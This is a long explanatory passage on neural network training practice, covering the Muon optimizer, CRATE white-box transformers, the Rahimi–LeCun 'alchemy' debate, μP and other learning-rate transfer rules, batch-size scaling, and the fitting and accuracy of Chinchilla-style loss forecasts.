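The update no longer includes the strengths, so it moves equally far in every direction that appears in the gradient. Suppose one direction has strength 4, a hundred others have strength 0.1, and η is 0.1. An ordinary gradient step, scaled to stay within the limit, moves 0.1 in the strong direction but only 0.0025 in each weak one. To a first approximation, this step lowers the loss by 0.425, while the equalised step lowers it by 1.4 because the weak directions together contribute 1.0.

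Finding all the directions exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon avoids this by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the whole table. A simple version replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which turns each strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the directions unchanged. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Muon uses a polynomial that raises small strengths faster but leaves them only roughly equal. Muon applies this polynomial to a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one.

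The resulting update rule depends on what we limit. If we limit the sum of the squared entries of ΔW instead, the same calculation gives ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step length. If we limit the largest entry, every parameter moves by the same amount, as in Adam (AdamW without its separate weight decay) with its running averages switched off. The mathematics does not determine which limit suits a transformer. Simon and colleagues list why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on large language models as one of the field's open problems.

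Muon still needed work before it could train large models. It applies only to the weight tables inside the network, so developers usually train the embeddings and output layer with AdamW. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that it had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates for tables of different shapes. It found that Muon, with these changes, needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Later that year the company released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified Muon.

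The size of the saving is still disputed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW more carefully than most comparisons do. The fastest alternatives, including Muon, were then 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A poorly tuned baseline can apparently exaggerate the gains from a theory-derived method as easily as those from any other. Muon clearly works at very large scale, but how much it saves there is less certain.

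### CRATE and a network with a stated purpose

Muon replaces one part of an existing recipe. CRATE, which Yaodong Yu and colleagues presented in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), is a more ambitious attempt to derive the whole architecture. They start from a description of what the network's internal vectors should look like. The vectors should be varied overall, so that they preserve information, but each should fit into one of a few simple groups and have few nonzero entries. In symbols, the network should increase

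R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z is the collection of vectors, one for each token or image patch. R is roughly the number of bits needed to record these vectors to a given precision, R_c is the number needed when each group has its own code, and ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z.

Recording a vector's component along one direction takes ½ log₂(1 + r) bits, where r is the variance in that direction relative to the precision required. If the vectors vary in two directions with r = 15 in each, each vector takes 2 + 2 = 4 bits. If all that variance lies in one direction, r is 30 and each vector takes only about 2.5 bits. Vectors that share a few directions therefore take fewer bits to record.

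Each CRATE layer takes two small steps towards the objective. The first lowers R_c by moving each vector towards others that resemble it. After some approximations, this step becomes a form of attention with one weight table per head, whereas an ordinary transformer has separate tables for comparing tokens and for passing on their content. The second step replaces the usual block that processes each position separately. It makes the vectors sparser by shrinking their entries and setting the negative ones to zero.

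The derivation gives the form of the layers, but the numbers in them still come from ordinary training on data. It also does not guarantee that the network will be competitive. The first CRATE models came close to standard vision transformers on image classification but did not match them. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) then widened the sparsifying block, gave it a second weight table and added another direct route past it. The large version reached 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These changes did not come from the original derivation, so the design still relied partly on trial and error.

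The best defence of CRATE is that engineers have spent years tuning ordinary transformers, and any replacement starts without that advantage. CRATE's layers also have a stated purpose, which makes them easier to inspect. But most of the evidence so far comes from images, and it does not show that the principle behind CRATE would have led anyone to a better language model.

### The charge of alchemy

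The argument over whether designers should rely so heavily on trial and error became public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy", according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017).

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He replied that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He said the demand for theory had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, partly because nobody could prove that their training would converge. They preferred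 methods with guarantees, which he compared to looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

LeCun is right about the history, but this only partly answers Rahimi, who agreed in *Response to Yann LeCun* that alchemical methods are useful and wrote that "math for math's sake won't help". Rahimi wanted experts to explain their intuitions through simple experiments and theorems, so that newcomers could learn them. He and Benjamin Recht added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the rigour they wanted was mainly better experiments, controlled like those physicists run, and the pre-norm study is close to what they asked for.

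Rahimi and Recht also pointed out a weakness in changing one thing at a time. Engineers adjust their architectures until the standard optimizers can train them. A new optimizer may then reduce the training error faster and still do worse on new examples, because the rest of the system was chosen to suit the old one. Running more seeds will not reveal this. Researchers would have to redesign the architecture and the optimizer together, which takes much more work, or have a theory of how they interact.

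### What theory has done for designers

More than eight years after Rahimi's talk, Simon and colleagues still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science". But they argue from five lines of evidence that a theory is on its way. They cite solvable models, limits in which large networks become simpler, and simple empirical laws. They also note that theorists have begun to separate the effects of different hyperparameters, and that very different networks often behave alike.

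One example of the fifth is that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Another is that as language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, although recent work shows that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Such regularities suggest that there is something simple to explain, but they do not show that the explanation will help anyone build a better model.

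One objection is that the theory mostly derives facts that experimenters already knew. The exceptions, forecasts of grokking delays and of the test error of kernel regression, concern small or simplified systems. Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents in advance as a decisive test of any theory that claims to explain scaling laws, but no theory has yet passed it reliably in realistic settings.

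A more practical complaint is that theory has done little for the people who train large models. Even μP, on this view, needs no grand theory, because engineers could find similar rules by measurement or from a very simple model. Simon disagrees about μP's importance. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, he said that μP was used a lot in the period of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling. He has a stake in this claim, and the leading developers publish too little for outsiders to check it. Still, a derivation of μP can be useful even if it is short.

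In the same interview, Simon compared a small network to a scale model of a bridge. The scale model is informative only if its builders know how strength changes with size. An ant, for example, can carry many times its own weight, but an ant as big as a person could not. Engineers can use a theory of how networks change with size to work out which measurements on a small network will carry over to a large one, even if the theory cannot predict what the large one will learn.

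He also counted the scaling rules that large laboratories find by experiment as an early form of theory. This overstates what theory has achieved, because if a measured exponent counts as theory before anyone has explained it, much of the trial and error described above would count too.

The theory also will not reveal the algorithms inside a particular trained network. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their work to physics and the reverse engineering of networks to biology, and expect the two to help each other. Research on modular addition partly supports that expectation, because reverse engineering found the algorithm that networks learn and theory then explained much of the timing of when they learn it. Nobody has explained a large language model as completely.

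### The missing theory of data

Some critics think that theorists should be studying the data instead of the networks. In image recognition, convolutional networks (an older design that applies the same small filters all over a picture) and transformers perform about equally well when they have the same compute, data and training recipe. If such different designs learn much the same thing, the explanation may lie in their training data. The no-free-lunch theorem also supports this view. It shows that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks, so a method that works well in practice must exploit some structure that real data share.

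The theorem also shows why data cannot be the whole explanation, because a learner has to be suited to the structure in the data. A program that only stored its training text could be given the same data as a language model and still make no predictions about a new sentence. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. That seems right, but the theory critics are asking for is the less developed of the two.

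The gap matters to designers because small experiments are also weakest here. Lourie and colleagues can compare two architectures by their loss because earlier work found that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they reach the same loss. This no longer holds when the data change. A new mixture of text might give a lower loss simply because it is easier to predict, without making the model better at anything people want from it. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to changes in the model and leave the choice of data to future work.

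## Carrying settings from small models to large ones

An engineer who has settled on a design still has to choose its settings, above all the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues needed dozens of trials at each size before a pattern emerged, and nobody can afford dozens of trials of a full-size model. So engineers tune a small model and then need a rule for converting its best settings into good ones for the large model. One such rule, the maximal update parameterization (μP), comes from theory. The alternative is to measure the best learning rate at several small sizes and extrapolate.

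### Why the best learning rate moves

Using a small model's learning rate unchanged in a larger one can fail badly. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image network at widths from 256 to 8,192, where width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Under the standard rules, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over this range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest or made its training diverge.

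The reason lies in how sums grow. Each output of a layer is a sum of n products:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. But the gradient for each weight contains the matching input, so a training step tends to move all the weights in directions that push h the same way, and the changes add up. Adam moves each weight by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. If every input has size 1 and all the changes line up, one step therefore changes h by η × n. With η = 0.01, that is 2.56 at width 256 and 81.9 at width 8,192.

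### The rules of μP

Muon's derivation limited how much a step may change a layer's output. μP also requires this change to be the same at every width. In the sum above, η × n stays constant only if η is proportional to 1/n. A hidden-layer learning rate of 0.01 tuned at width 256 therefore becomes 0.01 × 256/8,192, or about 0.0003, at width 8,192.

The other rules follow from similar counts. Random starting weights need a variance of 1/n to keep h at the same size, and the standard rules already provide this. The output layer needs a smaller starting variance, 1/n², because training soon lines up its inputs with its weights, and the sum then grows in proportion to n. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, keeps the same learning rate as width grows because the number of inputs feeding each of its outputs does not change. Engineers usually set the constants so that μP and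 the standard rules agree at the width they tune.

| Setting | Rule as width n grows | Width 256 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers, starting variance | 1/n | 0.0039 | 0.00012 |
| Hidden layers, Adam learning rate | 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Output layer, starting variance | 1/n² | 0.0039 | 0.0000038 |
| Output layer, Adam learning rate | 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Embedding layer, Adam learning rate | unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 |

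μP also requires a change to attention in transformers. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. The standard design divides this sum by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, while μP divides it by the number of entries itself, because training makes the two vectors correlated.

Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would stop the hidden layers from changing too much, but the embeddings of a wide model would then hardly learn. The embedding layer's learning rate may account for much of μP's advantage. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that settings transfer about as well under the standard rules as under μP once the embedding layer's learning rate does not depend on width.

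### The first transfer experiments

The best-known demonstration used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Yang and colleagues shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and ran a random search for good settings on this small model. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model once. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and it performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

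Yang and colleagues disclose two flaws in their comparison. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the model with the transferred settings ran at a higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the original one. So the experiment shows that a large model can train well with settings from a tiny one, but not how much of the gain came from the settings.

A smaller experiment on translation gave a cleaner comparison. With the same compute, the researchers could try 5 combinations of settings directly on a 40-million-parameter model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. Transferring settings from the narrower model with μP gave a median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 for direct tuning. The lower quartiles differed more, at 35.27 and 33.62, so the main benefit was avoiding unlucky searches. When they copied the small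 model's settings without μP, training diverged.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used versions of μP. It adds that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, that Grok-2's configuration files suggest it used μP, and that the GPT-4 report cites a key μP paper. This gives some support to Simon's claim about μP's importance, though the citation does not show that OpenAI used μP.

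### What failed transfer looks like

To check whether a learning rate transfers, engineers run a sweep, training models of several widths at a range of learning rates. They plot the final loss against the logarithm of the rate, which gives a U-shaped curve for each width. If transfer works, the lowest points line up vertically and the wider models' curves lie below the narrower ones. If it fails, the lowest points drift, usually towards smaller rates, and the curves cross, so a wider model does worse than a narrower one at some rates.

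Near its lowest point each curve is roughly a parabola:

loss ≈ lowest loss + C × (log η − log η*)²

Here η* is the best learning rate and C measures how sharply the curve bends. If training at ten times the best rate raises the loss by 0.1, then by this formula training at twice the best rate raises it by only 0.009. Small errors therefore add little to the loss, but large ones can add much more than the parabola suggests, because training diverges when the rate is high enough.

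Transfer can also look better than it is when the loss changes little with the learning rate. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that the learning rate mattered less in runs with 20 tokens per parameter, a tuned weight decay and suitable batch sizes than in their short runs. A learning-rate sweep under such conditions is weak evidence that the transfer rule is right.

### Deeper models and longer runs

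Large models are deeper as well as wider, and the original μP rules cover only width. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so the total change grows with the number of blocks L if the outputs all point in the same direction. Researchers therefore multiply each block's output by L^(−α) and adjust the learning rates to match, but they disagree about whether α should be ½ or 1.

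Dey and colleagues compared α = ½ and α = 1 on models with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with α = 1, a scheme they named CompleteP. They argue that α = ½ leaves individual layers lazy. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than μP to reach the same loss when each method used its best model shape, and 34.4% less with 179 layers.

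Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, could not reproduce the failure at α = ½. In their runs, settings transferred with both values of α, and α = ½ gave a slightly lower loss in the largest model. They point to an error in the public code for CompleteP, which gave every layer the same value of a small constant in AdamW. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the code, but nobody has shown that this error explains the disagreement.

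The best learning rate also falls as training gets longer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it fell roughly as 1/√κ when they trained for κ times as many steps with the same batch size. Earlier work by Johan Bjorck and colleagues found exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model's size, so the square root is a middle value and won't fit every model. The exponent may also depend on the schedule by which the rate falls during training, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues used only one shape of schedule in these tests. When they tried 4,842 schedules on runs of five lengths, the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best one for a longer run.

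They then tuned separate settings for different parts of a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens. They carried these settings over to a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, which took over 400 times the compute. On the small model, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones. The separate settings still helped on the larger model, but the speed-up fell to about 1.3 times.

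### Larger batches

Engineers often increase the batch size, the number of tokens per update, so that more chips can work in parallel. The oldest guide to adjusting the learning rate in response is the linear scaling rule, under which doubling the batch size should double the learning rate. Two plain gradient steps at learning rate η, with gradients g₁ and g₂, move the parameters by η(g₁ + g₂) in total. A single step on both batches uses the average gradient, (g₁ + g₂)/2, so it needs a learning rate of 2η to move the parameters equally far. This holds provided that the gradient barely changes between the two small steps.

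Adam calls for a gentler rule because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. In small batches this size is mostly random noise, which falls as the square root of the batch. A batch four times as large halves the noise, so Adam already makes twice as much progress per step at the old rate. Doubling the rate makes up the rest of the four small steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this square-root rule kept the best rate in place, and that without it the best rate drifted. Combined with their rule for training length, it gives

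new rate = old rate × √(batch factor / token factor)

Four times the tokens halves the rate, and a batch four times as large doubles it again.

The measured exponent is not always exactly ½. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which uses a different kind of optimizer, reports that the best learning rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.56. With that exponent, an eightfold increase in the batch size multiplies the rate by 3.2, compared with 2.8 under the square-root rule and 8 under the linear rule.

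No learning rate can rescue a batch that is too large. Once the average over a batch is close to the true gradient, more tokens per step add little. The critical batch size marks roughly where this happens. *Power Lines* (2025) defines it as the fewest tokens that could reach a given loss, divided by the fewest steps that could. In the usual formula,

tokens needed = fewest tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

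At a tenth of the critical batch size, a run needs 10% more tokens than the minimum but 11 times the minimum number of steps. At the critical batch size, it needs twice the minimum of each.

The critical batch size depends mostly on the amount of training data. For a model with 302 million parameters, one group measured it as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. A run of 100 billion tokens then has a critical batch size of about 3.4 million tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used this formula with a 20% safety margin and rounded down to a power of two, which would give 2.1 million here. For the 5.5 trillion training tokens of the large Olmo 3, the formula gives about 22 million, so the actual batch size of 8 million looks safe, although this is a long extrapolation.

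The critical batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that in earlier Olmo models it was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers started with small batches and enlarged them during training, which let a 1-billion-parameter model reach a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

### Fitting a law to small runs

Engineers can also do without a derivation. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at up to seven learning rates. They fitted a parabola to each size's losses to find the best rate, and extrapolated the losses from about 120 billion tokens to 500 billion. They then fitted one formula to all the best rates:

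best rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Doubling the number of parameters, N, lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the number of training tokens, D, lowers it by 22%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested this formula against an extended version of μP on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a similar Chinese test, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

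They suggest that newer architectures have removed part of the problem that μP was meant to solve. Their models normalise the vectors that attention compares, and under the standard rules the internal signals did not blow up with width. When they removed this normalisation, the attention scores blew up as Yang and colleagues had described. Using separate learning rates for four parts of the network also brought almost no gain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did see a gain, but they tuned more parts and more kinds of setting.

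The result is a serious challenge to μP, but it comes from one family of models and one training recipe. Fitted laws are tied to their recipe even more closely, because changing the optimizer or the schedule changes which rate is best, as *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) stresses. They can also curve on logarithmic axes. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), the best rate for large models and datasets was higher than a straight line through the smaller runs predicted. Extrapolating along data size worked much better, and the rate it predicted needed only 2% more training compute than the true best rate.

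### Why μP works at ordinary widths

The theory behind μP concerns infinitely wide networks, while real ones are a few thousand wide. Hayou (2025, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*) proved that in networks without nonlinear operations, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows, whereas under the standard rules it approaches zero. But a proof about the limit does not show how wide a network must be to get close to it.

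Transferring a learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller model size than the loss does. If the loss had also stopped changing by that size, nobody would need the large model. Yang and colleagues observed that the best learning rate does settle much earlier than the loss, but could not explain why.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a precise condition for when tuning a small model takes less compute than tuning a large one directly. Suppose the gap between the loss at width n and its infinite-width value is proportional to 1/n. If the error in the best learning rate also shrinks as 1/n, the extra loss it causes shrinks as 1/n², because the loss curve is approximately a parabola near its lowest point. Tuning the small model then takes less compute.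 If the error shrinks only as 1/√n, the extra loss shrinks no faster than the gap, and transfer has no lasting advantage over tuning directly.

μP alone does not guarantee the good case. Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial task on which the best rate for a two-layer network stayed put up to a width of 8,192 and then jumped. A sweep at smaller widths would have given no warning.

They also investigated why settings transfer better in language models. At each step they split the fall in loss into the part from the few most effective directions in each layer's weights and the part from all the rest. In transformers trained with Adam, the first part made up most of the fall and was nearly the same at every width, while the second part grew with width. So the best learning rate may depend mainly on a few directions that small and large models share. With Muon the fall was spread over many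 more directions, so learning rates may not transfer as well as they do with Adam.

Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, is another quantity that barely depends on width. Under μP, it settled at about the same level in narrow and wide networks, while the training loss kept differing. Sharpness limits how high the learning rate can go. In the one-parameter model the curvature is 8, so the limit is 2/8 = 0.25. The finding fits the pattern, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that the link between sharpness and the best learning rate is still unclear.

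### The dispute over weight decay

Kosson and colleagues challenge the derivation of μP, which assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs while the weights do not. In their language-model runs, this was true only briefly at the start. Each batch held about a million tokens and no layer was wider than 6,144, so a token's output depended mostly on interference from the updates for other tokens. The weights also came to consist mainly of past updates. From then on, a step that changed the weights by 1% changed the layer's output by roughly 1% at any width, so the smaller steps μP prescribes for wide models were too small.

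Weight decay can correct this. In the usual implementation of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the decay. Growth from the updates and shrinkage from the decay eventually balance, and the size of a step relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). When width increases from 256 to 8,192, μP divides η by 32. If λ stays at 0.1, the relative step ends up 5.7 times smaller. Raising λ to 3.2 keeps ηλ, and therefore the relative step, unchanged. Kosson and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred well only when λ was raised this way. Several groups had already noticed this without knowing why.

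On this account, weight decay eventually cancels μP's correction for width, leaving only a gentler start to training. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping μP's learning-rate rule and instead raising the rate exponentially from a low value. This gave good transfer, though it took some tuning and was less stable at high rates. A longer linear warm-up did not work as well.

This could affect the comparison between μP and fitted laws. Zhou and colleagues write that they kept weight decay proportional to the learning rate. If they did so as the models grew wider, the μP runs used the wrong weight decay, and part of μP's deficit would come from that rather than from transfer itself.

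The practical rules are therefore better supported than the explanation for them. A 1/n learning rate works for hidden layers if weight decay rises to match, but the argument that led to it applies only to the beginning of a run. Real projects also train wider models for longer, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) identifies longer training as a major remaining difficulty. Theorists have begun to study that case in linear regression and shallow linear networks.

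## Forecasting the loss of a training run

Once engineers have chosen a design and its settings, they extrapolate from small runs to predict what loss the full-size run will reach, before paying for that run. They use the same calculation to decide how large to make the model and how much text to train it on.

### Fitting the formula

Engineers train a family of small models that differ in size and in amount of training text, record each model's final loss, and fit a formula to the results. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

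loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit has to supply the other five numbers.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" has thousands of reasonable continuations. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, which means that even the best possible predictor would typically give the correct token a probability of only about 18%. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents a and b set how fast these extra losses shrink. With a = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters removes 21% of the size term.

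Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law had no floor. It made the whole loss proportional to N^(−0.076), so halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The exponents 0.076 and 0.34 look very different mainly because 0.34 applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. With unlimited data, the total loss on Hoffmann and colleagues' curve falls as if its exponent were 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

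Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then searched by computer for the five constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses. Their measure of error gave little weight to outliers, so that one failed run could not distort the whole curve. Such a search can get stuck on a poor answer, so they started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the choice of starting values as entirely heuristic.

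### Choosing the size of the model

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. Suppose a team makes its model 1% larger and its training text 1% shorter. The size term falls by about a% of itself and the data term rises by about b% of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Replacing D with C/(6N), where C is the compute budget, gives the best size and the best amount of text:

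N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

G is (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)), a constant that depends only on the fit. If a and b are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget. With ten times the compute, the model and its training text should then each be 3.2 times as large. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text.

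Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind had used to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and is cheaper to run.

Researchers have since found several causes of the earlier mistake. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists other causes that later studies identified, including how the Kaplan team counted parameters, how long the warm-up lasted, and that the team didn't retune the optimizer for each model size. Most of these distort the results of small models more than those of large ones, so they change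 the slope of the fitted line, and the resulting error grows as the line is extrapolated.

### Two fits to the same experiments

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed were also slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240. These are the two results:

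Hoffmann and colleagues: loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Besiroglu and colleagues: loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Part of the difference is rounding. Comments in the original paper's source files give b as 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all their runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the software searching for the best constants stopped before finding them. The same mistake made their error bars so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, they would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

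Putting three sizes of run into each formula shows how the forecasts differ:

| Parameters and tokens | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.580 | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 2.1 trillion and 42 trillion | 1.779 | 1.774 | 1.864 |

At Chinchilla's size, the losses predicted by the printed formula and the new one differ by 0.037. With 30 times as many parameters and 30 times as much text, they differ by 0.085.

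With unrounded constants, the original fit predicts almost exactly the same loss as the new one at a billion parameters, a size well inside the range of the experiments. The original adds a floor of 1.69, a model-size term of 0.36 and a data term of 0.48, while the new fit adds 1.82, 0.36 and 0.36. It is therefore hard to tell the two fits apart from runs of that size. As the model and the data grow, the model-size and data terms shrink and the forecasts approach their floors, which are 0.12 apart.

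In the last row, both versions of the original fit forecast a loss below 1.8172, the limit that no model, however large, could beat on this text according to the new fit. The new fit's own forecast in that row is only 0.047 above this limit, so the gap between the forecasts is nearly twice the improvement still possible under the new fit.

This uncertainty remains even with better software. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their floor. When they put back the five outliers, which were models trained on very little text for their size, the floor rose to 1.89. The forecast for Chinchilla then rises from 1.97 to 2.01, so including five of the 245 runs changes it about as much as correcting the original fit did.

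The forecast of the best model size is even less certain. For Gopher's budget, the unrounded original constants give 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The new fit gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this error because two other methods, which did not use this formula, had given about 20 tokens per parameter. But by the new fit, the 40-billion-parameter model's loss would have been only 0.003 higher than the best possible, and the best split between parameters and tokens would have reached the same loss with about a tenth less compute. The loss hardly changes near the best split, so the experiments do not locate it precisely. At 10²⁶ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

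### How close the forecasts have come

The most convincing tests are forecasts published before the run ends, because nobody can then adjust the formula to suit the result. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has done this at least twice. To forecast the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series, the team fitted a scaling law to smaller models trained with the same recipe. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the run.

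The second forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and a similar compute budget. The forecast loss was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The run finished with a lower loss, which is better for the model but still an error in the forecast.

Other tests have gone less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the lower-compute runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and used it to predict the loss of the higher-compute runs. The formula describes the whole dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the same formula predicted too high a loss for the largest models tested, which had about a billion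 parameters.

Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them at 268 million. Careful tuning of settings helped, and letting the learning rate fall towards the end of every small run cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%. They still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, even when the law is real.

Marin's result shows that the method can be very accurate across a 300-fold increase in compute when the recipe stays fixed. The result is weaker evidence of accuracy over a much longer extrapolation, or when a laboratory changes its data and architecture between the small runs and the large one.

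### What spoils a forecast

The formula contains only N and D, so it cannot account for anything else that changes between the small runs and the large one.

The mix of training text is the most common example. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and got a floor of 1.87 and a value of 0.353 for both exponents. For a model the size of Chinchilla, these constants forecast a loss of 2.02, compared with 1.97 from Besiroglu and colleagues' fit to the original data. This difference would not make either model better, because they would be predicting different text, but a team that used the wrong constants would get a forecast that was off by 0.05.

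The advice on how to split compute between model size and data carries over to other datasets somewhat better. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code. The number of tokens per parameter can still change. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), based on 117 models trained on code, concludes that code needs more data for a given model size. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek found higher-quality text needs less.

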